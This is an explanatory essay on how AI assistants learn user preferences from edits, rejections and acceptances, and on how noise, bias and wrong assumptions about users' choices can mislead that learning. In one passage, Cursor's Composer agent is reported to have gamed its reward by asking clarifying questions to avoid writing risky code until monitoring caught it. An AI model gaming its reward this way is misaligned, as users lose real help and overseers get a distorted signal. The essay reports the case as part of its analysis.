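# Learning user preferences from edits and rejections: what the signals show, how they mislead, and whether users can check what was learned

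## How an assistant learns from what users change and refuse

In preference learning from user reactions, an AI assistant infers what a person wants by observing what they do with its work, so they don't have to fill in a settings page. The assistant drafts an email, suggests a line of code or proposes an action, and the user changes it, refuses it or lets it stand. The assistant uses what it infers from that reaction to shape what it offers next time.

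Large products already work this way. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto memory" in which the model writes itself notes about the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. The feature is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. ChatGPT builds a memory from past conversations in the background, without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version of that process and put the scale of the task at hundreds of millions of users. The technology site Thurrott reported in June 2026 that the rollout was starting with paying subscribers in the United States.

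Learning from edits and rejections raises two questions. The first is what these reactions show about a user's wishes. The second is whether the user can find out what the assistant has inferred and correct it where it is wrong, which matters mainly because the reactions are an imperfect guide.

### The loop, and one email

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a series of rounds. Each round starts with a context x, which includes the user's request and anything else the assistant can see, such as the text on the screen or the calendar. The assistant writes a draft y, and the user turns it into a version fit for use, y′. The assistant then receives a penalty c = Δ(y, y′), where Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns y into y′.

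Before the next round, the assistant has to infer a preference that would explain why the user changed y to y′, and store it. It then uses this learned preference to write the next draft. The aim is to keep the user's total editing low over all the rounds. The assistant learns each time it is used, so there is no separate training period beforehand.

Suppose a user asks for a short email to a colleague, and the assistant drafts: "Hi Sam, I hope you are having a good week. Here is the Q3 report." The user deletes "I hope you are having a good week," changes Q3 to Q2, and sends the email. Counting in whole words (Gao and colleagues count word fragments), the edit distance is nine, from eight deletions and one substitution.

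The substitution corrects an error, since the report covers the second quarter and the draft named the wrong one. An assistant would be mistaken to conclude from it that "this user prefers Q2". The deletion may show that the user dislikes pleasantries in every email, or only in emails to Sam, or it may mean only that the two of them had just spoken. The total of nine would be the same in each case. It also weights the pleasantry eight times as heavily as the error, though sending the wrong quarter's figures would probably have been worse.

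Gao and colleagues allow for users editing both to suit their own taste and to make the text more correct. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *UPSHIFT* that when a user asks for changes in a conversation, a single revised answer may reflect a factual correction, a new topic or a failed revision.

### Kinds of reaction

Unlike most other reactions, an edit supplies a replacement. In a rejection, the user refuses a draft, suggestion or proposed action without replacing it, for example by closing the draft to Sam unsent or telling the assistant not to send it. An acceptance is an explicit act of taking what the assistant offers, such as pressing a key or approving an action. A non-edit occurs when the user sends the draft as is or leaves it untouched.

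Systems differ in how they treat text that the user leaves alone. Gao and colleagues record an unedited draft as y′ = y, with an edit cost of zero. If the edit distance stays below a small threshold, their method, CIPHER, stores the preference it used to write the draft as the correct one for that context. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also assigns zero cost to an unchanged draft, which it calls an "empty edit". In the code-completion experiment in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, by contrast, the editor logs a suggestion as not accepted if the user types something else or fails to press Tab within ten seconds. Doing nothing therefore counts as approval in one system and rejection in another, though the user has expressed neither.

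Some designs record users' reactions in more detail. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that offers people fragments of their own past instructions to reuse and logs whether they accept, reject, replace or revise each one. When an assistant acts on a person's behalf, the person's reactions also concern how often it should ask before acting, and whether that differs between work and private life. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models on such preferences, which change over time and show only in the user's reactions, and found that none of them worked reliably yet.

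An assistant can mistake a user's agreement to one proposal for a general preference. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) compared three memory systems on conversations in which the assistant proposed an arrangement. On average, 75% of the stored memories recorded the arrangement as a general preference when the user agreed explicitly, and 35% did when the user agreed only implicitly. One of the systems, LangMem, stored general preferences almost regardless of the user's reaction, at a rate of 79% after implicit agreement and 77% when the user had not taken up the proposal at all.

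### Why developers want the signal

The established alternative is to collect comparisons from paid raters. A developer shows the raters two or more answers to the same prompt, and they mark which they prefer. The developer then trains the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones.

Such data is slow and expensive to collect. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with much of the early batches likely to be thrown away. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the labour cost of one human-labelled comparison at about $1.30. Comparisons that AI models both wrote and judged cost them one or two cents each, and training on these worked at least as well at every budget where they tried both. This weakens the argument from cost alone, since a developer who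 only wants cheap comparisons can have a model make them.

Neither the hired rater nor the AI judge can say what the particular person who asked for the email wanted. Misra and colleagues base their case largely on this point. Users edit because they need the result, so they have a stake in getting it right, and they make the edits during ordinary use, so nobody has to be paid for them. A single edit also provides three kinds of training material: the finished version is an example to imitate, the pair of versions is a comparison in which y′ beats y, and the edit distance is a penalty to reduce.

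Another reason to watch what users do instead of asking them is that people are poor judges of what help they want, at least with writing. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) concludes that stated preferences mislead a system that optimises for them, and recommends learning from which suggestions users take, how long they deliberate and how often they override. It also warns that this kind of learning risks manipulating users' trust unless the system shows them what it has learned.

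An assistant can also learn from many users at once. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model that suggests the programmer's next change. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. They explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, but it produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Because one model serves everybody, a programmer with unusual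 habits gets suggestions that suit the other users.

### Four places to keep a preference

The simplest way to store a preference is as a text note. After the email to Sam, the assistant might write "prefers emails without a polite opener" in a file and read it before drafting the next one. Claude Code's auto memory consists of such files, and Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines of their index at the start of every conversation.

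An assistant can also store the edits themselves and generalise from them later. It would keep the draft to Sam with the version the user sent, and consult both when a similar email comes up. Promptile does something close to this when a user repeatedly rewrites a certain kind of fragment. It keeps the rewritten version and favours it in similar situations. It also lowers the ranking of fragments the user often rejects.

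An assistant can also represent a user's preferences using the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model works. Wang and colleagues record these states for the model's initial answer in a conversation, h₀, and for a later answer that follows the user's feedback, h₁, and take the difference, d = h₁ − h₀. They average the differences over all of one user's conversations to get a direction, v. When the user asks something new, they add a multiple of v to the hidden states as the model writes. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, or produce a written statement of the preference. The averaging assumes that one-off changes, such as Q3 to Q2, will point in different directions and cancel out, while the effect of a recurring dislike of openers will remain.

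In a test with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best version of the method raised the Elo rating of the smaller of two models from 1364 to 1605. Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head wins. Another AI model judged the responses, so real users have yet to confirm the gain.

Finally, a developer can retrain the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this for its coding agent, Composer. The company turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result against its test suites and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, Composer's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A preference learned this way is not stored as a separate item that anyone could point to.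 How much users can inspect therefore depends a good deal on how preferences are stored.

### Noise and bias

Reactions can mislead through noise or bias. Noise is random error, such as a slip of the hand or an overlooked sentence, and it averages out as reactions accumulate. Bias pushes errors in one direction, so collecting more reactions makes the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

Suppose a user wants 150-word emails, and an assistant's drafts alternate between 100 and 200 words. A careful user edits every draft to 150 words but makes mistakes in 10% of them, leaving the email 50 words too long or 50 words too short equally often. The average length of the finished emails will typically be off by about 5 words after 10 emails and by about half a word after 1,000. Another user with the same preference makes no mistakes but never lengthens a draft. This user cuts the 200-word drafts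 to 150 and sends the 100-word drafts unchanged, so the average is 125 words after either 10 or 1,000 emails.

Once the assistant settles on 125 words, it writes drafts of that length, and the user, who still won't lengthen anything, sends them unchanged. The edit distance drops to zero, a perfect score by the assistant's own measure, even though every email is 25 words shorter than the user wants.

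Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe when averaging would remove the effects of strain on paid raters' judgements. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out as ratings accumulate. If they persistently push judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them, even when raters don't influence one another. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

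*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) offers some evidence from simulations that deliberately corrupted ratings before training models on them. With random noise in 30% of the data, the models still accounted for more than half of the variation in the ratings. Distortions that shifted ratings in one direction or compressed the rating scale did more damage, and at 50% contamination the models accounted for less than 40% of the variation. Because these two figures come from different amounts of corruption, the gap between them somewhat overstates the difference between random noise and the other distortions.

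Paid judgements aren't fully reliable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of them and found that the raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Cursor met both problems while training Composer. The Composer team calls its training signal noisy and uses very large batches of data, which is the right way to handle noise. But at one point the reward penalised bad code but not unwritten code, so Composer learned to put off risky changes by asking clarifying questions. More data would have taught it to write less and less. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and had to change the reward function to stop it.

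## What an edit shows about the user's wishes

An edit shows what the user changed and what they replaced it with, but not why. Before a model can learn from it, a developer has to decide whether to use it as an example, a comparison or a penalty. Misra and colleagues examine when each use works, and each fails for a different kind of user.

### Three ways to train on the same edit

A policy π gives the probability π(y | x) that a model writes text y in context x. The policy that wrote the drafts is π_ref. As before, y is the draft and y′ is the user's version.

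A developer who treats the user's version as a text to imitate looks for the policy that makes those versions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

This formula doesn't include the draft, so the model learns from the email to Sam exactly what it would have learned if the user had written the email from scratch.

That is fine if users fix everything they dislike, but many stop once the draft is better. Suppose every draft has three features a user dislikes, such as a polite opener, long paragraphs and a formal sign-off, and the user fixes one of them at random each time. Each feature then remains in two thirds of the user's versions. A model trained to imitate those versions will write the opener in about two emails out of three, whether it is trained on fifty edits or a thousand.

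The idea that users improve a text without perfecting it is older than chat assistants. In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims described users of systems such as search engines as returning a slightly better result than they received, but not necessarily the best one. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to edited text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They say such text is typically not a gold standard.

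Even a finished edit can be a bad example for a model to imitate, because users know things the assistant doesn't. If the user adds "as we agreed on Tuesday" to the email to Sam, the phrase is right in that email, but a model that imitates it learns to mention agreements it has no record of. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, looked for such additions in notes that an AI product had drafted for 30,000 patient encounters and that clinicians could then edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that rested on information the model never had. One of the researchers checked 20 cases by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which lowers the estimate to 45.6%. That figure is rough because so few cases were checked, but the share is clearly large.

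Jeong and colleagues built a shareable dataset to test what happens when models imitate such edits. Three small language models drafted summaries of real hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to bring it closer to the summary a clinician had written. Training directly on the edited texts made all three models cover more of what clinicians include, but also write more that the patient's records didn't support. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When the researchers first undid the edits that had no basis in the records, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy.

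The second option is to treat the edit as a comparison that the user's version wins. Misra and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on paid raters' choices:

maximise the average of log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

Each fraction is a text's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the new policy stays to the old one. The expression grows as the new policy moves probability from the draft towards the user's version.

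Half-finished edits do less harm here. In the example with three disliked features, the user sometimes removes the opener and never adds one. Whenever only one of the two versions has an opener, the other is treated as better, so training consistently discourages openers. Information the model lacked probably remains a problem, since an email that mentions Tuesday's agreement is still treated as better than the draft that doesn't.

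Finally, a developer can use only the edit distance. Training then has two steps. It fits a function f(x, y) that predicts how much editing a draft will need, by making the squared error (f(x, y) − Δ(y, y′))² small on average. Then it looks for a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost and don't stray far from the old model's:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

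From the email to Sam, the model learns only that its draft was nine words off, not which words were wrong. Edit distance is only loosely related to how badly a draft missed the user's wishes, which limits how well this works. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested the relationship by giving writing models different parts of a simulated user's true preferences and measuring how much the user edited the results. The correlation between having the right preferences and the edit distance was −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect match. Distances varied substantially even between drafts written from identical preferences.

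### Which way edits run

Training on comparisons requires the user's version to be better than the draft, at least as a rule. Misra and colleagues state the rule as an equation. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the user turns draft y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy, the one with the best trade-off between little editing and staying close to the original model. They assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

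Under the balance equation, users may edit either of two texts into the other, but they edit more often towards the one the ideal policy favours, in proportion to how strongly the policy favours it.

Take two versions of an email, A with the opener and B without it, and let B be three times as likely as A under the ideal policy. The balance equation then makes an edit from A to B three times as likely as the reverse. Say the user turns 30% of A drafts into B and 10% of B drafts into A. If the assistant drafts A and B equally often, 200 drafts produce 30 edits from A to B and 10 from B to A. B therefore wins 30 of the 40 comparisons between them. In symbols:

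P(B beats A) = (½ × 0.3) / (½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.75

The result depends on how often the assistant drafts each version. If it wrote B three times as often as A, 200 drafts would give 50 As and 150 Bs, with 15 edits in each direction. The probability would be 0.5, and training on this pair would not push the model toward either version. In general, the probability depends only on the difference between the two texts' expected edit costs. DPO assumes a relation of this form when it learns from paid raters, which is how Misra and colleagues justify using DPO on edits.

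The assumption can handle noise, since edits that make a text worse, like the 10 in 40 above, are outweighed by the majority as data accumulate. But it doesn't protect against bias, because a text counts as "ideal" here only based on whether users edit it or leave it alone. If users cut more readily than they add because cutting is less work, the shorter text counts as ideal.

Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a small chance, γ, of arriving at the best text from any draft. This assumption fails for a user who wants 150-word emails but never lengthens a 100-word draft. Misra and colleagues construct an artificial example in which the balance equation holds, but they don't test whether real people's edits satisfy it.

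### What the choice costs

Under these assumptions, a round of editing closes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the texts and what the ideal policy would write. If γ is 0.2, up to four fifths of that distance may remain. A model that imitates users' versions learns to produce these partly improved texts, so half-finished edits are a source of bias. The error bound that Misra and colleagues prove for imitation therefore includes a term that doesn't shrink as edits accumulate.

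The bound for comparisons has no such term, but it depends on coverage, which means the logged drafts and edits must allow a fair test of the policies under consideration. The poorer the coverage, the more edits the method needs. Learning from cost doesn't need the balance equation, but it has its own coverage requirement. It works best when the cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

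Which method is best therefore depends on things a developer can't easily know in advance, chiefly how thoroughly users edit. Misra and colleagues propose to train several policies and let the user's editing choose among them. Their procedure tries each policy once. After that, for each new request, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the procedure has used that policy, and α is a constant. The subtracted term is large for policies it has rarely tried, so a policy with one unlucky start gets another chance. As rounds accumulate, the average cost decides.

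They tested this on email writing and summarisation, using language models to simulate the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every item in a fixed list of preferences, and a "weak" user edited it to satisfy a random selection of the items. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for each kind of user. All 200 test requests used the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

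| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user in training | Emails, strong user in training | Emails, weak user in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

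The imitation results for summaries fit the theory. Imitation cut editing by more than 40% with a strong user in training, but by almost nothing with a weak one. DPO did better than imitation with weak users, but on summaries with a strong user it did worse than no training at all. Some of that poor result may be a technical fault, because the models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition. The researchers left out the cost-based method because they found it hard to implement.

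Choosing among policies did not come first in any of the four settings, but it never did very badly. Misra and colleagues measured each method's largest shortfall from the best one, which was 0.159 for choosing among policies and 0.161 for adding the two objectives together, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding the objectives also led to less editing in three of the four settings. The same pattern appeared when a different language model played the user at test time. Misra and colleagues point out that choosing can't be the best method where one policy is always the best, since every trial of the others leads to some extra editing. A developer who doesn't know how thorough the users will be might still use it to avoid a very bad result.

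### Putting the preference into words

In earlier work, Gao and colleagues tried to describe the user's preference in words instead of changing the model's weights. Retraining a model for every user would be expensive, and it might invalidate the safety testing done before release. The user can also read and change a description. They called the set-up PRELUDE and their method for it CIPHER.

After the email to Sam, CIPHER would give GPT-4 the draft and the version the user sent, and prompt it for a short phrase that explains the change, such as "concise, no pleasantries". CIPHER stores this phrase with a list of numbers that represents the context. When the user requests another email, CIPHER compares the new context with the stored ones and retrieves the phrases for the one or five most similar contexts. If it retrieves five, it prompts GPT-4 to merge them into one. CIPHER then adds the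 resulting phrase to the instructions for the next draft.

CIPHER prompts GPT-4 for the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". This wording leaves GPT-4 little room to answer that the user made an edit because the draft named the wrong quarter, or because the user had just spoken to Sam. CIPHER therefore stores a description of style whatever the reason for the edit.

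Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails. The summary task used five kinds of document and the email task used four, and the simulated user had a fixed preference for each kind. For example, encyclopedia pages had to be summarized as brief bullet points, and news articles as stories for young children. The assistant wasn't told which kind of document it was working with.

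Without learning, the user's edits to the summaries totaled 48,269 word fragments, or about 240 per summary. The best version of CIPHER reduced the total to 32,974, and a version that retrieved only one phrase reduced it to 33,926. With an assistant given the true preferences from the start, the total was 6,573, so CIPHER achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction. For emails, the total fell from 31,103 to 8,391, compared with 1,851 with the true preferences.

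Two simpler learners ignored context. One inferred a single preference from the first five edits and kept it, while the other inferred a single preference again each round from all the edits so far. On summaries their totals were 65,218 and 57,915, both worse than no learning, though both learners helped with emails. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single preference pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by itself, which makes more work for the user when that style is wrong. Using more edits didn't solve this for the second learner, because it still assumed that one preference fits every document.

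CIPHER's own inferences were mixed. Gao and colleagues reviewed its failures on summaries and found that it most often went wrong when turning an edit into a phrase describing the user's preference. The phrases often left out that the user wanted short sentences or a story in the second person. Some mistakes also persisted. For research abstracts, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER had correctly inferred the emojis but had also added bullet points, which weren't part of this preference, and the error remained in round 193.

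CIPHER's large reduction in editing on emails can hardly have come from matching the right preference to the right situation. Its retrieval was supposed to find earlier emails based on the same kind of document, but it did so only about 26% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from picking at random among the four kinds. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues repeated the email task and told the assistant which kind of document it had. The one-phrase version of CIPHER cut the average edit distance from 48 to 12, yet its description came closest to the correct preference in only 3% of cases. That figure is low partly because the preferences for different kinds of email overlap a good deal. Even so, a drop in editing is weak evidence that an assistant has understood why the user edits.

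### A user with nothing but preferences

In almost all of these experiments, a language model played the user. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4, which first judged whether a summary suited a person who likes a given style. If it didn't, a second request told GPT-4 to revise the summary to meet that style. This design made the preference the cause of every edit, so no edit happened because the user was in a hurry or had just spoken to Sam. For summaries, the second request didn't include the original article, so GPT-4 had nothing to check the facts against while it edited.

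The edits were also unusually easy to interpret. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the user rewrites a report on a diamond robbery as a fairy tale that begins "Once upon a time", which leaves little doubt about the style the user wants. Deleting an opener reveals much less, and edits of that size are common in ordinary work. Jeong and colleagues similarly criticize the experiment for simulating edits without evidence about how real users edit.

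Gao and colleagues ran a small check with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the strongest competing method's in 73.3% of the pairs. Three people also edited 20 texts, some written by CIPHER and some by the assistant that knew the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 76.7% of the other assistant's, and their edits came to 211 word fragments for CIPHER and 98 for the other assistant.

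In both parts, however, the researchers assigned each participant a preference to follow. The check shows that people can recognise and apply these styles, but not whether CIPHER would learn what a person wants when nobody has written it down beforehand. Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks, again with simulated users, and left a study with people to future work. The evidence so far is that these methods can recover a preference when nothing else influences the edits.

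### Why the opener went

With real users, the reason for an edit is uncertain. The deleted opener in the email to Sam has at least five possible explanations, and each leads to different expectations about the user's next emails.

| Explanation | What would set it apart |
|---|---|
| The user dislikes polite openers in general | The user deletes them in emails to other people too |
| The user is brisk with Sam | The user deletes them in new emails to Sam and keeps them for others |
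| The two had just been in touch | The opener stays when the user next writes to Sam after a gap |
| The user was in a hurry | Deletions cluster on busy days or in emails that go out within seconds |
| The user knew that Sam was having a bad week | The user writes something more fitting in its place, or openers return once the trouble has passed |

A single deletion is consistent with all five. Suppose the assistant considers the first two equally likely, and that under either one the user would delete the opener from an email to Sam nine times out of ten. The odds are still even after one deletion, or after fifty if all fifty emails went to Sam. Now the user writes to Priya. A user with a general dislike of the opener would delete it nine times out of ten, while a user who is brisk only with Sam would delete it perhaps one time in ten. A single deletion in the email to Priya therefore moves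 the odds to nine to one in favor of a general dislike.

The assistant therefore needs a variety of edits, and a larger number of similar ones is no substitute. If it had already stored "dislikes polite openers", all fifty emails to Sam would be consistent with that note without testing it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method, PROSE, includes a check like this, though it learns from texts the user has written independently instead of from edits. The check splits a description into separate claims, scores each claim against several of the user's texts, and drops those with too little support. In one case it removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only a particular passage. The check improved the results by less than 2%, partly because the claims it removed had rarely done any harm. It is also limited by the range of texts available, so if every stored email went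 to Sam, the claim "dislikes polite openers" would pass.

Human experts also find it hard to tell whether an edit is an improvement in general or reflects one clinician's personal preference. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to make this judgment for 25 of their simulated edits. Three experts judged every edit, and all three agreed on only 16. The automatic tagger matched the experts' verdict on 13 of the 25, roughly the result expected by chance. The experts could see the draft, the edited version and the summary that a clinician had written for the same patient, which is more information than an assistant has when it sees one deleted sentence.

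All of the tests for the opener also depend on the assistant continuing to write openers. If it drops them everywhere after the email to Sam, the user has no opener to delete in the email to Priya. The only sign that the inference was too broad would then be the user typing one in.

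## What a rejection, an acceptance or no reaction shows

A rejection gives the assistant less information than an edit, which includes the user's own version. If the user closes the draft to Sam without sending it, the assistant can tell only that something else, or no email at all, was better. Suppose the assistant has eight versions of the email in mind and considers the user equally likely to want any of them. An edit that turns the draft into one of the other seven shows which version the user wants for this email, while a rejection only rules out one of the eight. The edit provides 3 bits of information, where one bit halves the possibilities, and the rejection provides about 0.2. Even that assumes the user rejected the draft because of its wording.

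### What the user was choosing between

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a model of how people give feedback to robots, and it carries over to drafts. They treat every reaction as a choice from a choice set C, which contains the options the person could have taken. If r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability of choosing it is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / [sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

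The probability of a choice therefore rises exponentially with its value. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. At β = 1, an option worth 2 points more than another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula as a description of someone who satisfices. Because the formula divides by the sum over all the options, an option's probability depends on what else was available.

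To learn from a reaction, the assistant uses the formula in reverse, estimating how probable the reaction would be under each possible account of the user's values. To do this, it needs to know C, the set of options the user was choosing from. C is known when a paid rater compares two answers on a screen, but when a user closes a draft, the assistant has to guess what the options were.

Suppose closing the draft to Sam has three possible explanations, all equally likely beforehand. This table gives each option's value to the user under each explanation, minus the effort of writing.

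| Explanation | Send the draft now | Send nothing | Write it oneself | Send the draft later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't want to email Sam | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The user wants different wording | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The user wants to send it later | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the choice was between this draft and nothing, a user who doesn't want to email Sam would reject the draft with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Under the other two explanations, the draft is better than nothing, so the probability of rejection is 0.12. One rejection therefore raises the probability of the first explanation from 33% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12 + 0.12), or 79%. The next table repeats the calculation for other choice sets, with β = 1 throughout.

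| Choice set the assistant assumes | Doesn't want to email Sam | Wants different wording | Wants to send it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| This or nothing | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| This or writing it myself | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| This now or later | 27% | 27% | 47% |
| All four options | 34% | 33% | 33% |

In each of the first three rows, a different explanation for the same rejection is the most likely. In the last row, the assistant allows for every option and sees only that the user closed the draft, so its beliefs barely change. Nearly everything it seemed to learn in the other rows came from its assumption about the choice set.

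If an assistant wrongly assumes what a rejection means, each further rejection strengthens the resulting bias. Suppose a user always prefers to write to Sam personally, but the assistant assumes the choice is "this or nothing". Each rejection multiplies the odds of "doesn't want to email Sam" over "wants different wording" by 7.4. After three rejections the odds are about 400 to 1, and the assistant might stop offering to write to Sam, whom the user emails every week.

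Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that a learner can detect a wrong choice set when the person does something the set doesn't contain. They recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe default behaviour. For example, an assistant that assumed the user could only accept its draft or send nothing can detect the mistake when the user closes the draft and then types an email to Sam.

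Other mistakes leave no such trace. In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, fuller one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper will pay more for fewer peanuts if the packet is flashy enough. Similarly, a user might send an assistant's overlong drafts because they don't know they can ask for shorter ones.

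Freedman and colleagues simulated small worlds where a robot learned from a person's choice of route, and measured the loss when the robot was wrong about which options the person had. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tried. The largest losses came when the robot wrongly believed that the best option had been open to the person and also overlooked some options that were. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like that of someone with the opposite preferences, and the robot learned those instead.

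What a reaction shows also depends on which other reactions were available. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either switch a robot off or push it onto another route. If every available push led through lava, the person would switch it off. A robot that took the unused pushes into account became surer that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch, and it did better in new settings. By the same reasoning, closing a draft shows more in a program where the user could have edited it on the spot, since the user apparently thought it wasn't worth fixing. But this inference depends on users choosing carefully between kinds of reaction. When the simulated person chose between them at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly. Many users probably choose whichever is less trouble, which Jeon and colleagues mention but don't model.

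Finally, people compare what they get with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A user used to good drafts may reject one they would have accepted a month earlier, so rejections can become more frequent even as the drafts improve.

### The programmer's state of mind

Code completion is the best-measured case because programmers see many suggestions and editors log the reaction to each one. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot as it worked in August 2022 in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). When the programmer paused, Copilot showed a continuation in grey text. The programmer accepted it by pressing Tab, or rejected it by pressing Escape or typing something different.

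In the study, 21 programmers each spent up to about 20 minutes on a task, then watched a recording and labelled each stretch with what they had been doing or thinking. The paper gives the number of Copilot suggestions as 1,096 in its introduction but 1,024 later, and reports that the programmers accepted 34% of the 1,024.

Acceptance varied with what the programmer was doing. Programmers accepted 80% of suggestions while they were checking them, but 11% while writing a prompt for Copilot and 7% while writing new code. Some of this gap arises because programmers stop to check suggestions that look promising. What they were doing just before the suggestion appeared is better evidence, because the suggestion can't have caused it. They accepted 58% of suggestions when they had been waiting for one, 22% when they had been writing a prompt and 17% when they had been editing their own code. Better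 suggestions could explain part of this difference, since Copilot may have had more information when the programmer had finished a prompt and was waiting.

The study was small, 11 of the programmers had never used Copilot, and code models have improved enormously since. Even with a better model, though, a programmer in the middle of a line has to choose between stopping to read a suggestion and carrying on, and may reject a perfect suggestion without having looked at it.

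De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) explain in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a programmer can reject a suggestion either because the model couldn't produce a good one or because the programmer didn't want one just then. They trained a filter to decide when to call the completion model, and to help tell the two causes apart, they looked at whether the programmer had asked for the suggestion. If a programmer pressed a key to request a suggestion and then rejected it, the researchers still counted that as a moment when help was welcome. They counted a rejection as a sign of bad timing only if the suggestion had appeared unasked.

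De Moor and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion can still be useful. It might remind the programmer of a function's name but get the arguments wrong. The programmer then types the line by hand, and the log records a rejection.

### Training on acceptance

Cursor trains its Tab model on these reactions, and the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe makes a suggestion worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, if an acceptance earns a and a rejection costs b, showing a suggestion with acceptance probability p pays when

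a p − b (1 − p) > 0, which means p > b / (a + b)

The threshold depends only on how the company weighs an unwanted suggestion against a useful one. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Jackson and colleagues mention a 2022 analysis that found GitHub Copilot was hiding suggestions that scored below 15%. If that score was a probability of acceptance, between five and six rejections cancelled out one acceptance. Logs of acceptances and rejections help a company estimate p, but they don't measure how much an interruption bothers the user, so the company has to get b from somewhere else.

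Cursor released the new Tab model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of coding (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement then came almost entirely from removing suggestions that users would have rejected. That is useful, but it doesn't mean users got 28% more help.

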